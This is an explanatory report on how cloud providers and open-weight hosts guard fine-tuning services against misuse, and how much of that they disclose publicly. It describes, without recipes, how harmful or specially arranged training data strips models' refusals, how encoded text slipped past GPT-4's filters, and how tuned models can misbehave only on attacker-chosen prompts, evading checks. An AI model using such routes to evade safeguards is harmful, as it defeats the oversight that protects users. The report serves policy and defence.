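# Public disclosure of fine-tuning safeguards by closed-model vendors and open-weight hosts

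## What is a hosted fine-tuning service, and where can it check for misuse?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it does one job better or answers in a particular style. With a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer sends the examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets a changed model to use. Closed-model vendors sell tuning of models whose inner workings they keep private, while open-weight hosts sell tuning of models that anyone can download. Most uses are routine, such as sorting support mail or grading survey answers. But the same service can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which gives providers a reason to check who is tuning what.

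### How a tuning job works

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's answers resemble a set of examples. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers, describes one fine-tuning job from start to finish. The staff used the host Together AI to tune Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on 98,000 Reddit posts, each paired with the name of the forum it came from. On 5,000 posts held back for testing, the model's accuracy at naming the forum rose from 41% to 78%. The training cost less than $5.

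Jobs can be this cheap because services rarely need to change every weight. They commonly use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The method freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each weight matrix it adapts. If the weight matrix W has d rows and k columns, the new matrices are B (d by r) and A (r by k), where the rank r is small, and the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the number of trainable weights falls from about 16.8 million to 131,072, or 0.8%. Together AI uses the method by default and gives a range of 0.1% to 1% for its jobs in *LoRA training and inference*. Microsoft also uses it for the closed OpenAI models that it tunes in its cloud.

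The trained part is called an adapter. It is often a file of a few hundred megabytes, and anyone with the same base model can load it.

What the customer gets back depends on the provider. A customer of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* uploads a text file of at least ten example conversations and receives a model ID, a name to use when sending prompts to OpenAI's servers, where the weights stay. OpenAI is winding this platform down and has closed it to new users, though existing users can start jobs for some months yet. A customer of Together AI can download the adapter, download the base model with the adapter merged in, or pay Together AI to run the result. Meta offers a similar choice in a limited preview of tuning for its Llama models.

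The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's interface, so the developer can see who uses it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model, by contrast, is a file that nobody can recall once it has been released.

### Why providers worry

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, describes experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models, and it cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's public service. The tuned models then helped with requests that the examples had not covered, including requests for malware. The researchers concluded that tuning had mostly removed a general tendency to refuse, exposing capabilities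 the models already had. Fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened the models' refusals, but to a lesser extent.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, that initially refused 82% and 100% of harmful requests. Refusals fell to 4% and 6% when harmful pairs made up 5% of the training examples, but were 95% and 99% after ordinary harmless tuning. The last result differs from the older finding on harmless datasets, possibly because of the newer models, the choice of data or the single pass over it.

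Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model refuse less often. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained two models on harmless examples specially arranged to do damage, and refusals dropped from 74% to 6% in one model and from 100% to 22% in the other. They counted any answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" as a refusal, which is a crude measure but does not explain drops this large.

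### Five points of control

A shop might want to train a model on 2,000 old exchanges so that it can answer mail about kitchen appliances. The provider can check for misuse at five points between the shop opening an account and the model answering its first letter.

Before a customer uploads any data, the provider can vet the account by asking for a name, a company and a payment card, and by checking the account's past activity. It can then refuse known abusers or limit fine-tuning to established customers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, suggests limiting risky features to users with a lower risk of misuse. But the provider learns nothing about the fine-tuning job from vetting, and an attacker with a clean record can pass as easily as a legitimate customer.

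Once the shop uploads its file, the service can screen the training data. A classifier (a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless) or a human reader goes through the examples before training starts. This screening differs from a format check, which confirms that the file has the right structure. Together AI runs a format check on uploaded files, according to Stanford RCpedia, but a file can pass that check and still contain harmful examples.

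Screening catches plain cases, such as bomb-making instructions, but does badly on data that looks innocent line by line. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) assembles eight attacks from the research literature, all of which get past basic content moderation of the training data. There may not even be a complete file to screen. Together AI sells a separate product in which customers drive the training from their own code, so the data can arrive piece by piece.

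While the job runs, the provider controls the process and can limit how training changes the model without deciding whether the data is harmful. *Surgery* (2026) describes a family of methods that keep the model close to its original, safety-trained state. A provider can also mix examples of refusal into the customer's data or restrict the settings customers can choose. These measures must still let the model learn the customer's legitimate task, which *Antibody* (2026) treats as the provider's central difficulty. The gains so far are modest. With 5% harmful data, one method that Li and colleagues tested raised refusals from 4% to 16% in one model and from 6% to 12% in the other, and none of the three methods they tried worked in every setting. The provider can also monitor technical signals, such as how quickly the model's error falls, but cannot infer the customer's purpose from them.

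Tuned-model evaluation takes place after training and before the customer may use the model. The provider sends the new model harmful requests and counts how many it answers. This can miss models that misbehave only when a prompt takes a form known to the attacker but not the tester. Egler and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a language model as an auditor. When the auditor could only run a standard set of 330 harmful prompts, it caught 19.4% of harmful fine-tuning jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It caught 56.2% of harmful jobs when it could also read the training data, question both the original and tuned models, and write code to adapt its tests.

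The 1% false-alarm rate is weakly supported, because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits, 20 on each of five harmless tuned models. Even if the figures are accurate, they would be a problem in practice. If a host runs 10,000 jobs a month and ten are malicious, the better auditor would catch five or six of the ten and also flag about a hundred honest customers.

A provider also has to decide which model to evaluate. OpenAI saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each of the last three passes over the data, and customers can use these checkpoints just like the finished model.

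Once the shop's model starts answering letters, use-time monitoring can cover the prompts and the answers. This is the only stage at which the provider sees what the customer does with the model, so monitoring can catch a fine-tuning job that passed every earlier check. But it intrudes on customers' privacy and can miss disguised text. Li and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-4 in which encoded text got past data screening, evaluation and output filters.

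### What ends with a download

If the customer downloads the weights, the provider can no longer monitor how the model is used or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who holds a model can easily disable any filter built around it, and that there is no reliable way to stop existing copies from spreading. The provider can still close the customer's account, but that doesn't stop the customer from running the downloaded model.

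The service can still do vetting, screening and evaluation before it hands the weights to the customer, and evaluation is the last check. Limits applied during training can partly outlast the handover because their effect is in the weights. However, the customer can keep training the model outside the service, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough further tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

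The most important distinction is whether a tuned model stays on the provider's servers or leaves them. This does not quite match the distinction between closed and open models, because an open-weight host that runs a customer's tuned model on its own machines can monitor it much as a closed-model vendor would.

An open-weight host can refuse a customer, but that customer can download the same base model and fine-tune it elsewhere, using a single graphics processor if the model is small. The host's checks can stop people who lack the skill or patience to do this, and can keep its own machines from being used for misuse, but they cannot prevent others from making the same fine-tuned model.

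### Six levels of disclosure

A provider may run all five kinds of check without telling the public about any of them. Public statements can be graded from 0 to 5 by how much they commit the provider to doing. The examples here are invented.

| Level | What the provider has published | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The documentation covers prices and file formats and never mentions misuse. |
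| 1 | Usage rules | "Customers may not train models to write malware." |
| 2 | A reserved right to check | "We may review training files at any time." |
| 3 | A stated check | "We scan every training file before a job starts." |
| 4 | Named categories and consequences | "We scan every file for malware and weapons instructions. A match stops the job, and a second match closes the account." |
| 5 | Thresholds or measured error rates | "We stop a job if we flag more than 0.5% of its examples. In our last test we caught 83 of 100 harmful files and wrongly stopped 2 of 400 harmless ones." |

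Each level applies to one check at one provider. The same company can be at level 4 for training-data screening and level 0 for tuned-model evaluation, and an average of the two would mean little.

A single word often separates level 2 from level 3, since a company that writes "we may review" instead of "we review" has committed to nothing. Level 5 covers both thresholds and error rates. A threshold explains when a job stops, but an error rate is more useful to an outsider because only it shows how often the provider gets it wrong. The levels measure disclosure rather than safety, so a company that admits to missing half of all harmful files is at level 5, while a company with an excellent secret system is at level 0.

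### Existence, disclosure and effectiveness

Three claims need separate evidence: that a provider says it screens training data, that it does screen the data, and that the screening keeps harmful data out. In its draft guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute separates at least two of these by asking developers to document a list of safeguards and, as a separate item, any evidence that the safeguards work.

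Disclosure is the easiest to establish. Anyone can read the provider's pages on a given date and note what is there.

It is harder to establish whether a check exists, because a provider may have one that those pages don't mention. It may leave the check out to avoid helping attackers, or because nobody has written the page. If a provider rejects a harmful file and gives the reason, that is good evidence of a check. If it accepts one, that is much weaker evidence than it seems that the provider has no checks. Screening may have run and missed the file, or the provider may rely on evaluation after training or on monitoring during use.

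To find out whether a check works, a tester has to run it on files known to be harmful and files known to be harmless, and count the mistakes on both. Egler and colleagues tested their auditor this way and published the method along with the results. Although their check is public, it missed more than four in ten of the harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate.

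## What have closed-model vendors disclosed about their checks?

OpenAI and Microsoft both say that they test a tuned model before the customer can use it, and both name the kinds of harm they look for. Microsoft also says that it screens the training data. OpenAI evidently does too, since customers receive error messages about it, but OpenAI doesn't mention this in its fine-tuning guide. Google documents only the monitoring of models in use. Amazon's statement about custom versions of its Nova models is also limited to models in use, and it commits Amazon to very little. OpenAI and Microsoft mention thresholds but don't disclose the numbers or any error rates, so neither company reaches level 5 on any check.

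OpenAI will also stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform from 6 January 2027, although Microsoft still sells fine-tuning of several OpenAI models.

### Screening the training data

Microsoft offers these models through its own cloud service, now called Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft says customers' training data is not available to OpenAI, so any screening there is Microsoft's job.

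Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (2025 version) gives the fullest account of that screening. The service automatically scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm while importing it. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. The customer pays nothing and gets a message with the categories found and a request to fix the data. This account is at level 4 on the disclosure scale.

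Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen the content filters on a model they have deployed, but that approval does not extend to fine-tuning. Ayala (2025) reports an example in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). Ayala's organisation had permission to modify its filters, but its job to train a classifier failed with an error that listed violence and the number 70, apparently a count of offending lines. The error concerned the validation file, which contains examples held back to measure progress, so Microsoft screens that file as well as the training examples.

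Ayala wrote that the classifier needed the flagged examples, so deleting them was no solution. It is hard to say whether flagging them was a mistake. The file probably did contain violent text, which the check is meant to detect, but a classifier has to learn from violent text to recognize it. Screening by content alone can't distinguish this customer from one who wants a model that writes threats.

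The four categories also don't cover all harmful content. A file of phishing emails or working malware need not contain any violence, sex, hate or self-harm. Microsoft may look for such content in other ways, but it doesn't mention it in its description of the data check.

OpenAI's guide explains how to format and upload a file and start a fine-tuning job, but it does not mention any check on the file's contents. However, a customer in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that can only come from such a check. According to the message, OpenAI's moderation system blocked the file because it had "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or because it was an attempt to create model outputs that violate them.

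The same customer reported that GPT-3.5 accepted the exact file that GPT-4.1, its two smaller versions and the GPT-4o models had rejected. The customer also reported running the examples through OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged none of them even at the very strict threshold of 0.001. If this is accurate, OpenAI screens files more strictly for some base models than for others, and it uses something other than its public classifier, or in addition to it. In that case, a customer could not use the public tool to find out in advance whether a file will pass.

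Outsiders can't tell whether this rejection was a false positive, because the customer did not post the data. The customer called it clean and fully compliant, but someone trying to get a harmful file past the check would say the same. The thread is good evidence that the check exists, but not of how often it makes mistakes.

The two companies word their rules differently, which could matter to ordinary customers. OpenAI's phrase "too many examples" implies that it tolerates a few bad ones, while Microsoft refers to how severe the content is and sets no minimum amount. If a customer had threatened to burn the place down in one letter among the appliance shop's old mail, OpenAI would presumably let the file through, but Microsoft's description suggests that the single letter could stop the job.

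Google describes no screening of customers' training data. *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a guide from July 2026, covers the steps from a file in cloud storage to a working model. The customer chooses a base model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, can change the default number of passes over the data and adapter size, and starts the job. When the status changes to "Succeeded", the model is ready to test. Google mentions no check on the file's content at any step. In an older overview of tuning, Google gives the maximum file size (1 gigabyte, or 10 million text examples) but also mentions no content check.

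That puts Google at level 0 for training-data screening, but Google may still reject harmful files. OpenAI screens files, though someone who read only its guide would have concluded that it doesn't.

### Testing the finished model

Once training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harm. Microsoft's evaluation uses the same four categories as its data check. Matched up by name, the two lists look like this:

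| Microsoft's category | OpenAI's nearest categories |
|---|---|
| Violence | Violence; threatening harassment |
| Sexual | Sexual content; sexual content involving minors |
| Hate and fairness | Hate; threatening hate |
| Self-harm | Self-harm intent; self-harm instructions |
| No clear counterpart | Illicit acts; propaganda; advice; sensitive data; highly sensitive data |

The biggest difference is in the last row. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, and its example is how to shoplift. Many of the requests that worry providers, including requests for malware, would fall there. OpenAI lists 13 categories, but it defines four of them (advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data) as content of that kind "that violates our policies", so a company tuning a model to answer legal questions can't learn from the list which legal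 advice would count against it.

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories fell short. It does not publish the thresholds, the number of test prompts or how it grades the answers.

Those numbers would matter to honest customers as well as to critics. Suppose OpenAI sent a model 50 prompts in one category and blocked it if more than five answers failed (both figures are invented). A model that gives a bad answer 8% of the time would fail four prompts on average, but by chance it would exceed the limit in about one run in five. Testing 13 categories makes a wrongful failure more likely. If a sound model has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each category, and the results are independent, it has a 12% chance of failing at least one.

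A customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* reported that a tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's evaluation. The customer then retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had once produced a passing model, and the new model failed too. The data consisted of questions about data analysis, each paired with a plan for answering it. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence and that new jobs should work. This suggests a fault in the evaluation, or a change to it, more than bad luck. A second poster in *Fine-tuning blocked* had a similar complaint about a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later.

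Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so failures like these are not always evaluation errors. Without seeing the test results, neither the customer nor anyone else can tell whether the evaluation was wrong or the model's refusals weakened.

OpenAI gives a blocked customer more information than it gives the public. Each job's record includes "moderation_checks" events, which show the results by category and what OpenAI did about them. OpenAI suggests that customers use these details to decide which categories to work on before retraining. For ideas on what data to add, it refers them to its Model Spec, a public document of rules and examples for how its models should behave. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

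OpenAI's job logs sometimes show more about its checks than its guide does, which mentions only the 13 categories. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer posted the log of a job from early 2026. Training finished and OpenAI created the model, but during the evaluation against its usage policies, a test called "refusals_v3" hit an internal error. The job failed after the third attempt at the test. The test's name suggests that OpenAI checks whether a tuned model still refuses what it should, and "v3" may mean this is the third version of the test. The log also suggests a cautious design, since OpenAI marked the job as failed when it couldn't complete the test, rather than approving the model.

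Microsoft tests a tuned model by simulating a conversation with it. It says the test follows its approach for base models and looks for harmful answers in the four categories. If the rate of harmful answers is higher than Microsoft accepts, the customer can't deploy the model. The error message lists the categories in which the model scored too high and includes instructions to review the training data and resubmit. Microsoft does not charge for the training run in that case. It does not disclose what rate it accepts, how long the simulated conversations are or how many it runs.

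Microsoft runs these tests in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geographical area as the customer's other resources, and does not store training data in connection with them. The service keeps only the final assessment, "deployable" or "not deployable". This protects customers' data but limits accountability. If that is all it keeps, Microsoft could count the models it has blocked but could not review the test conversations to see how many of those verdicts were wrong.

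Neither company says whether it evaluates every checkpoint that customers can use. OpenAI says that it assesses "the resulting model" after a job is complete, but not whether it runs the 13 tests on each of the three checkpoints available to customers. If it tests only the final model, a customer whose model is blocked might still have two slightly less trained versions. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer who pauses a job gets a checkpoint to deploy only after Microsoft has completed its safety evaluations. Microsoft also offers the three most recent checkpoints when a job finishes normally, but the guide does not mention evaluating those.

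Google's guide again describes no safety test, nor any other check that a tuned model must pass before the customer can prompt it. Google offers an evaluation after tuning, as an optional preview feature in one region, but the customer chooses what it measures. Google's example scores fluency. A customer could write a safety metric instead, but only the customer would act on the result. Google's sample output shows an endpoint (an address for sending prompts) for each intermediate checkpoint as well as for the finished model.

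### Which models Microsoft checks

The 2025 version of Microsoft's safety page named GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft has since changed its range, and its customization guide now lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, o4-mini (a model trained to reason before answering) and four open-weight models. GPT-5 is available in a private preview.

Microsoft's transparency note on OpenAI's models, a newer document, repeats the main promise without naming any models. Microsoft says it has added evaluation steps to detect harmful content in the training and outputs of "advanced fine-tuned models", with thresholds that customers can't modify. It does not define "advanced". GPT-4.1 is newer than every model on the 2025 list, so it would be odd if Microsoft left it out, and the rule about paused jobs shows that safety evaluations still run on at least some OpenAI models. But Microsoft's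 public wording has become less specific. The transparency note alone would earn level 3 for both checks, because it names neither the harm categories nor what happens to a customer who fails a check.

Microsoft tunes o4-mini and GPT-5 by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a grader (a program or model that scores the answers) and training pushes the model towards high scores. A customer could submit harmless data but use a grader that teaches harmful behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that comply with dangerous requests. Microsoft's safety page describes a scan of the training data and does not mention graders. If Microsoft counts these models as advanced, its test of the finished model should still apply.

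Microsoft's customization guide, the document a customer would follow to run a job, describes no automatic checks on uploaded files except format checks. As with OpenAI, someone who read only the main guide would not know that Microsoft screens content.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes a three-step shutdown of the company's self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July 2026 it extended this to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

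Tuned models already in use will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 to shut down on 23 October 2026. Its guide still lists GPT-4.1 nano as a model that customers can tune, along with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it reserves the right to move faster if safety or compliance requires it.

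OpenAI recommends in its fine-tuning guide that customers evaluate their tuned models, and directs them to its Evals platform. It has scheduled that platform to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to close on 30 November, more than a month before the last tuning jobs. It suggests that customers move to a separate tool, Promptfoo.

OpenAI's screening and 13-category test apply to new jobs, so from January its disclosure will describe how it vetted the models still running, not how it handles newly submitted harmful files. Outside researchers have also lost most of their chance to test these checks, because organisations with no history of fine-tuning have been unable to start jobs since May. OpenAI's notice covers self-serve tuning and leaves open whether it will tune models for selected customers under private contracts.

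In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) told current customers that they could keep training both models, and that Microsoft Foundry would be the only place to do so. Hundreds of customers had already used tuned versions of the models. In 2025, Microsoft had also promised to let tuned models run after their base models were retired. Future checks on tuned OpenAI models therefore depend mostly on Microsoft. The most detailed public account of those checks is a 2025 page about a preview feature.

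### Monitoring tuned models in use

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes the safety test but not how OpenAI monitors a tuned model afterwards. Microsoft says that it evaluates prompts and answers in real time and filters harmful content, for both base and tuned models. A separate system looks for patterns of abuse. If it detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, normally by another AI model and if necessary by authorised employees. Those employees can see only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern.

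Some large customers can apply to have Microsoft stop storing their prompts for human review. If Microsoft approves, automated review may continue, and if it finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Preview features, which would include the private preview of GPT-5 tuning, may follow different abuse-monitoring rules.

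Google has a similar system, which it described on a page last updated on 8 May 2025. It uses automated classifiers to detect abuse. If they flag something suspicious, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 30 days, and authorised employees may read them and contact the customer. Google may suspend customers who don't respond, or who abuse the service severely or repeatedly. Customers may ask for an exemption from logging, but Google does not say whether the classifiers still run for those it exempts.

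The page covers Google's large language models when customers use them through the company's cloud platform. It does not mention tuned models or training data. It appears to include tuned Gemini models, though this is an inference from the wording. They run on the same platform and are still mostly Google's model, and it would be strange for Google to monitor the original but not the tuned version.

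Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, gives the weakest assurance. Its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers Nova Forge, a programme through which customers build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models, and SageMaker Inference, the service that runs them. AWS states that the service "implements automated abuse detection mechanisms" and that it uses classifiers to find harmful content in prompts and answers. But AWS is at level 2 on the scale because it says only that it "may run these classifiers on Amazon Nova Forge Model usage".

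AWS says it may use classifiers or hash matching to detect images of child sexual abuse. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. If AWS detects such an image in a customer's prompt, it will block the request and may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the U.S. clearing house for such reports. For other suspected violations, AWS may ask the customer for information and may suspend access if the customer does not cooperate.

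AWS also states that no human reviews or has access to the prompts and answers, and that the service does not store them. Microsoft and Google let employees read flagged text in some circumstances. AWS's approach is better for privacy, but if the classifiers wrongly flag an honest customer, nobody at AWS can check the conversation, because AWS has kept only the classifier's scores. The customer may also have to pay for the failed request, whereas Microsoft waives its training charge when a model fails its safety evaluation.

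### Nova and Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Most of what remains unknown about Amazon concerns Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers, including Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon began offering fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku there in 2024. It is unclear whether customers can still tune it, or whether Amazon or Anthropic screens the data and tests the result. It is also unclear what checks Amazon applies when customers tune Nova models in Bedrock.

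Amazon can treat customers differently according to their purpose. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announces that customers with an approved business case may adjust moderation in four domains (safety, sensitive content, fairness and security). Customers have to apply through an account manager, and some controls stay fixed for everyone, including those that protect children and preserve privacy. At launch in October 2025, the option covered two models, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, in one U.S. region.

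This kind of approval could help a customer like Ayala, whose legitimate work needs violent examples. But AWS describes it as a setting for processing and generating sensitive content, and does not mention fine-tuning. The omission matters because at Microsoft, an approval to loosen the filters on a deployed model did not apply to the training file.

### Disclosure levels by vendor

Of the five points of control, vendors disclose least about vetting accounts and limiting what training can do. OpenAI now restricts who can fine-tune based on their past use of the platform, but it does so as part of closing the platform, not to screen for misuse. In its transparency note, Microsoft mentions a registration form through which customers get their uses approved. This is a stated check on access to the models in general. No vendor describes a safety measure that acts during training.

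In the table, a 0 means that the vendor's tuning documentation does not mention the check. General usage policies and contracts, which the table excludes, could raise some of these scores to 1 or 2. For Amazon, "not established" is fairer than 0 because its Nova Forge document covers only deployed models and is unlikely to describe screening or testing. OpenAI's guide is undated but includes the wind-down notice, so that version is from May 2026 or later. Microsoft's transparency note is also undated but mentions GPT-5.4.

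| Point of control | OpenAI | Microsoft (OpenAI models) | Google (Gemini) | Amazon (Nova Forge) | Amazon Bedrock (Nova, Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account vetting | 0 (2026) | 3, for model access in general (undated) | 0 (July 2026) | Not established | Not established |
| Training-data screening | 0 (2026), though error messages reveal a check | 4 (2025) | 0 (July 2026) | Not established | Not established |
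| Limits during training | 0 (2026) | 0 (2025) | 0 (July 2026) | Not established | Not established |
| Tuned-model evaluation | 4 (2026) | 4 (2025) | 0 (July 2026) | Not established | Not established |
| Use-time monitoring | 0 (2026) | 3 (October 2025) | 3, without mention of tuned models (May 2025) | 2 (undated) | Not established |

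## What do hosts of open-weight models disclose?

Thinking Machines Lab, Together AI and Nebius ban harmful uses in their terms of service and reserve a right to monitor or screen at least part of what customers do. Their provisions on fine-tuning, data and monitoring don't commit them to scanning training data for harmful content or testing tuned models for safety. Fireworks AI explains in detail where customers' training data goes, but mentions no safety check at any step. These hosts reach at most level 2 on the disclosure scale, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft reach level 4 for some checks.

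### Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker

Tinker, a platform run by the U.S. company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers fine-tune the company's own models and open models from other developers. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last revised on 10 January, make customers responsible for all the datasets they upload. Customers must ensure that the data suits their purpose, complies with the law and infringes nobody's rights. They also promise not to develop a model that breaks the law, and to cover the company's losses if someone brings a claim over their fine-tuning.

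Thinking Machines Lab reserves the "right (but not the obligation) to monitor" customers' use of the service and their content, by automated or manual review. It may do this to check whether customers comply with its terms and the law, and for "other trust and safety purposes". Customer content includes training datasets, prompts and answers, so the company could scan every training file before training starts or have an employee read one, but it hasn't promised to do either. It is therefore at level 2 for both training-data screening and use-time monitoring.

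The words in brackets probably protect the company from a claim that it promised to look for misuse and did not. They also mean that outsiders cannot treat the clause as evidence that the company has a working check for misuse.

It is less clear that the company has reserved a right to test tuned models. Its definition of customer content covers prompts, answers and datasets but does not mention the models customers produce. The company could perhaps rely on its right to monitor "use of the Services", but its terms do not say that it might send test prompts to a tuned model.

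The acceptable-use policy attached to the terms bans fraud, the promotion of hatred or violence, pornographic and threatening material, and anything else the company considers harmful or objectionable. It does not mention a model's refusals. A customer who uploaded 300 phishing emails would break the ban on fraud, but a file that only trains a model to begin every answer with "Certainly" contains no fraud or violence, even if the resulting model refuses less often. To act against a customer who uploaded such a file, the company would have to rely on its catch-all clause or wait until the customer used the model for something the policy specifically bans.

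If Thinking Machines Lab reasonably determines that a customer has violated the policy, it can suspend access immediately. It promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. It can also end the agreement. Departing customers normally have 30 days to export their data and tuned weights, unless the company removed them for a breach. Losing this period matters only to customers who haven't already downloaded their weights, which Tinker may allow for open models while the account is active.

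Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), updated on 15 July, is more specific. It applies to the company's own models and any modified versions, whether people use them through Tinker or download them. It bans using the models to help create biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties. It also bans malicious code, phishing, the sexual exploitation of children, and attacks on power grids and water systems.

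Users of these models must also not "circumvent, disable, or remove measures implemented in the Model Materials", for example by training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The quoted sentence later mentions conduct and content that the policy prohibits, but it is unclear how much of the sentence those words qualify. If they qualify all of it, a researcher who removes a model's refusals to study them may be within the rules, but otherwise any removal is a breach.

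In the policy, Thinking Machines Lab gives an email address for reporting incidents but does not describe any check for violations. The policy alone would be at level 1. Its ban on removing safeguards covers only the company's own models. A customer who tunes another developer's model on Tinker must instead follow that developer's licence and the January terms, so the same training file could break an explicit rule with one base model and not with another.

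### Together AI

Together AI reserves a similar right in terms dated 19 May 2026. It "may monitor" customers' use of its services to assess compliance, check the quality of its operations and make improvements. The services include fine-tuning, so this is level 2 for both training data and models in use.

Together AI bans material that is obscene, harmful to minors or unlawful, or that encourages conduct that could be a crime. Its terms, like Tinker's January terms, do not explicitly ban training away a model's refusals. They forbid customers to send the company any financial or medical information, or personal data such as birth dates and credit card numbers. The appliance shop might well break that rule by uploading its old mail. A simple program can find most card numbers, but Together AI's guide to preparing training files does not mention even this check.

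Together AI's *Data preparation* describes two stages of checks. The customer can first run a program that checks that the file is readable, has enough examples and is under the 100-gigabyte limit. After the upload, Together AI's servers check the structure in more detail, for example whether the speakers in a conversation alternate correctly. A file that fails gets the status "INVALID_FORMAT" and an explanation. The guide also lists statuses for files that are ready and files whose processing did not finish, but none for files that Together AI has rejected because of their content.

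This is slight evidence that Together AI does not check a file's content at upload, though it could still screen the file when the customer starts a job.

Customers can also upload data that they have already converted into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. Together AI would have to convert the tokens back into text before a classifier that reads ordinary text could screen them. That requires the tokenizer (the program that assigns the numbers) that the customer used, which may differ from the base model's. A host could get around this by asking customers which tokenizer they used.

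The only evaluation in the guide measures how well the model predicts examples the customer has held back, not whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Together AI can suspend or end a customer's access if it decides that the customer has broken its terms, or if it sees a credible risk of harm or liability. It promises to take reasonable steps to give written notice first.

### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI used to offer managed tuning, in which customers uploaded a dataset and Fireworks ran the job. It no longer accepts new supervised or preference-tuning jobs of this kind (preference tuning trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers). It now directs those customers to its Training API instead.

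Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* describes how customers write their own training program, convert their data to tokens on their own machines and send the tokens to Fireworks in batches. Fireworks runs each training step on its processors and then discards the batch. It never receives the original file or stores a dataset.

A check that scans a whole file before training would therefore have nothing to scan. Fireworks acknowledges that it receives the training content as tokens, so it could check each batch as it arrives. But it would be judging a few examples at a time while the model was already learning from them. If it stopped a job for having "too many" bad examples, as OpenAI does, the model would already have trained on the earlier ones.

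Testing the tuned model would be easier, because Fireworks keeps checkpoints for 30 days unless the customer asks it to delete them sooner. It says it does this so customers can restart jobs, and does not mention safety tests. The dataset requirements Fireworks listed for its older service were also about format and size, such as a minimum of three examples and a maximum of 3 million.

Databricks, a data company that also hosts open models, is making a similar change. *Prepare data for Foundation Model Fine-tuning (deprecated)* schedules the company's managed service for removal on 14 August 2026 and recommends a service that gives customers graphics processors for their own training. If more hosts do this, outsiders will learn less from asking whether a host screens uploaded files, because fewer customers will upload files.

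The best available record of Fireworks' usage rules is *Acceptable Use Policy*, an entry by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. According to the entry, Fireworks bans uses that are illegal, fraudulent or deceptive, that promote hatred, violence or harm, or that it finds "harmful or objectionable". Tinker's January terms contain an almost identical clause. ConductAtlas has found this type of clause at 286 of the 352 platforms it covers, and its examples from other platforms come from Mailchimp, TikTok and Tinder. The clause looks like standard language for online services and was probably not written with fine-tuning in mind.

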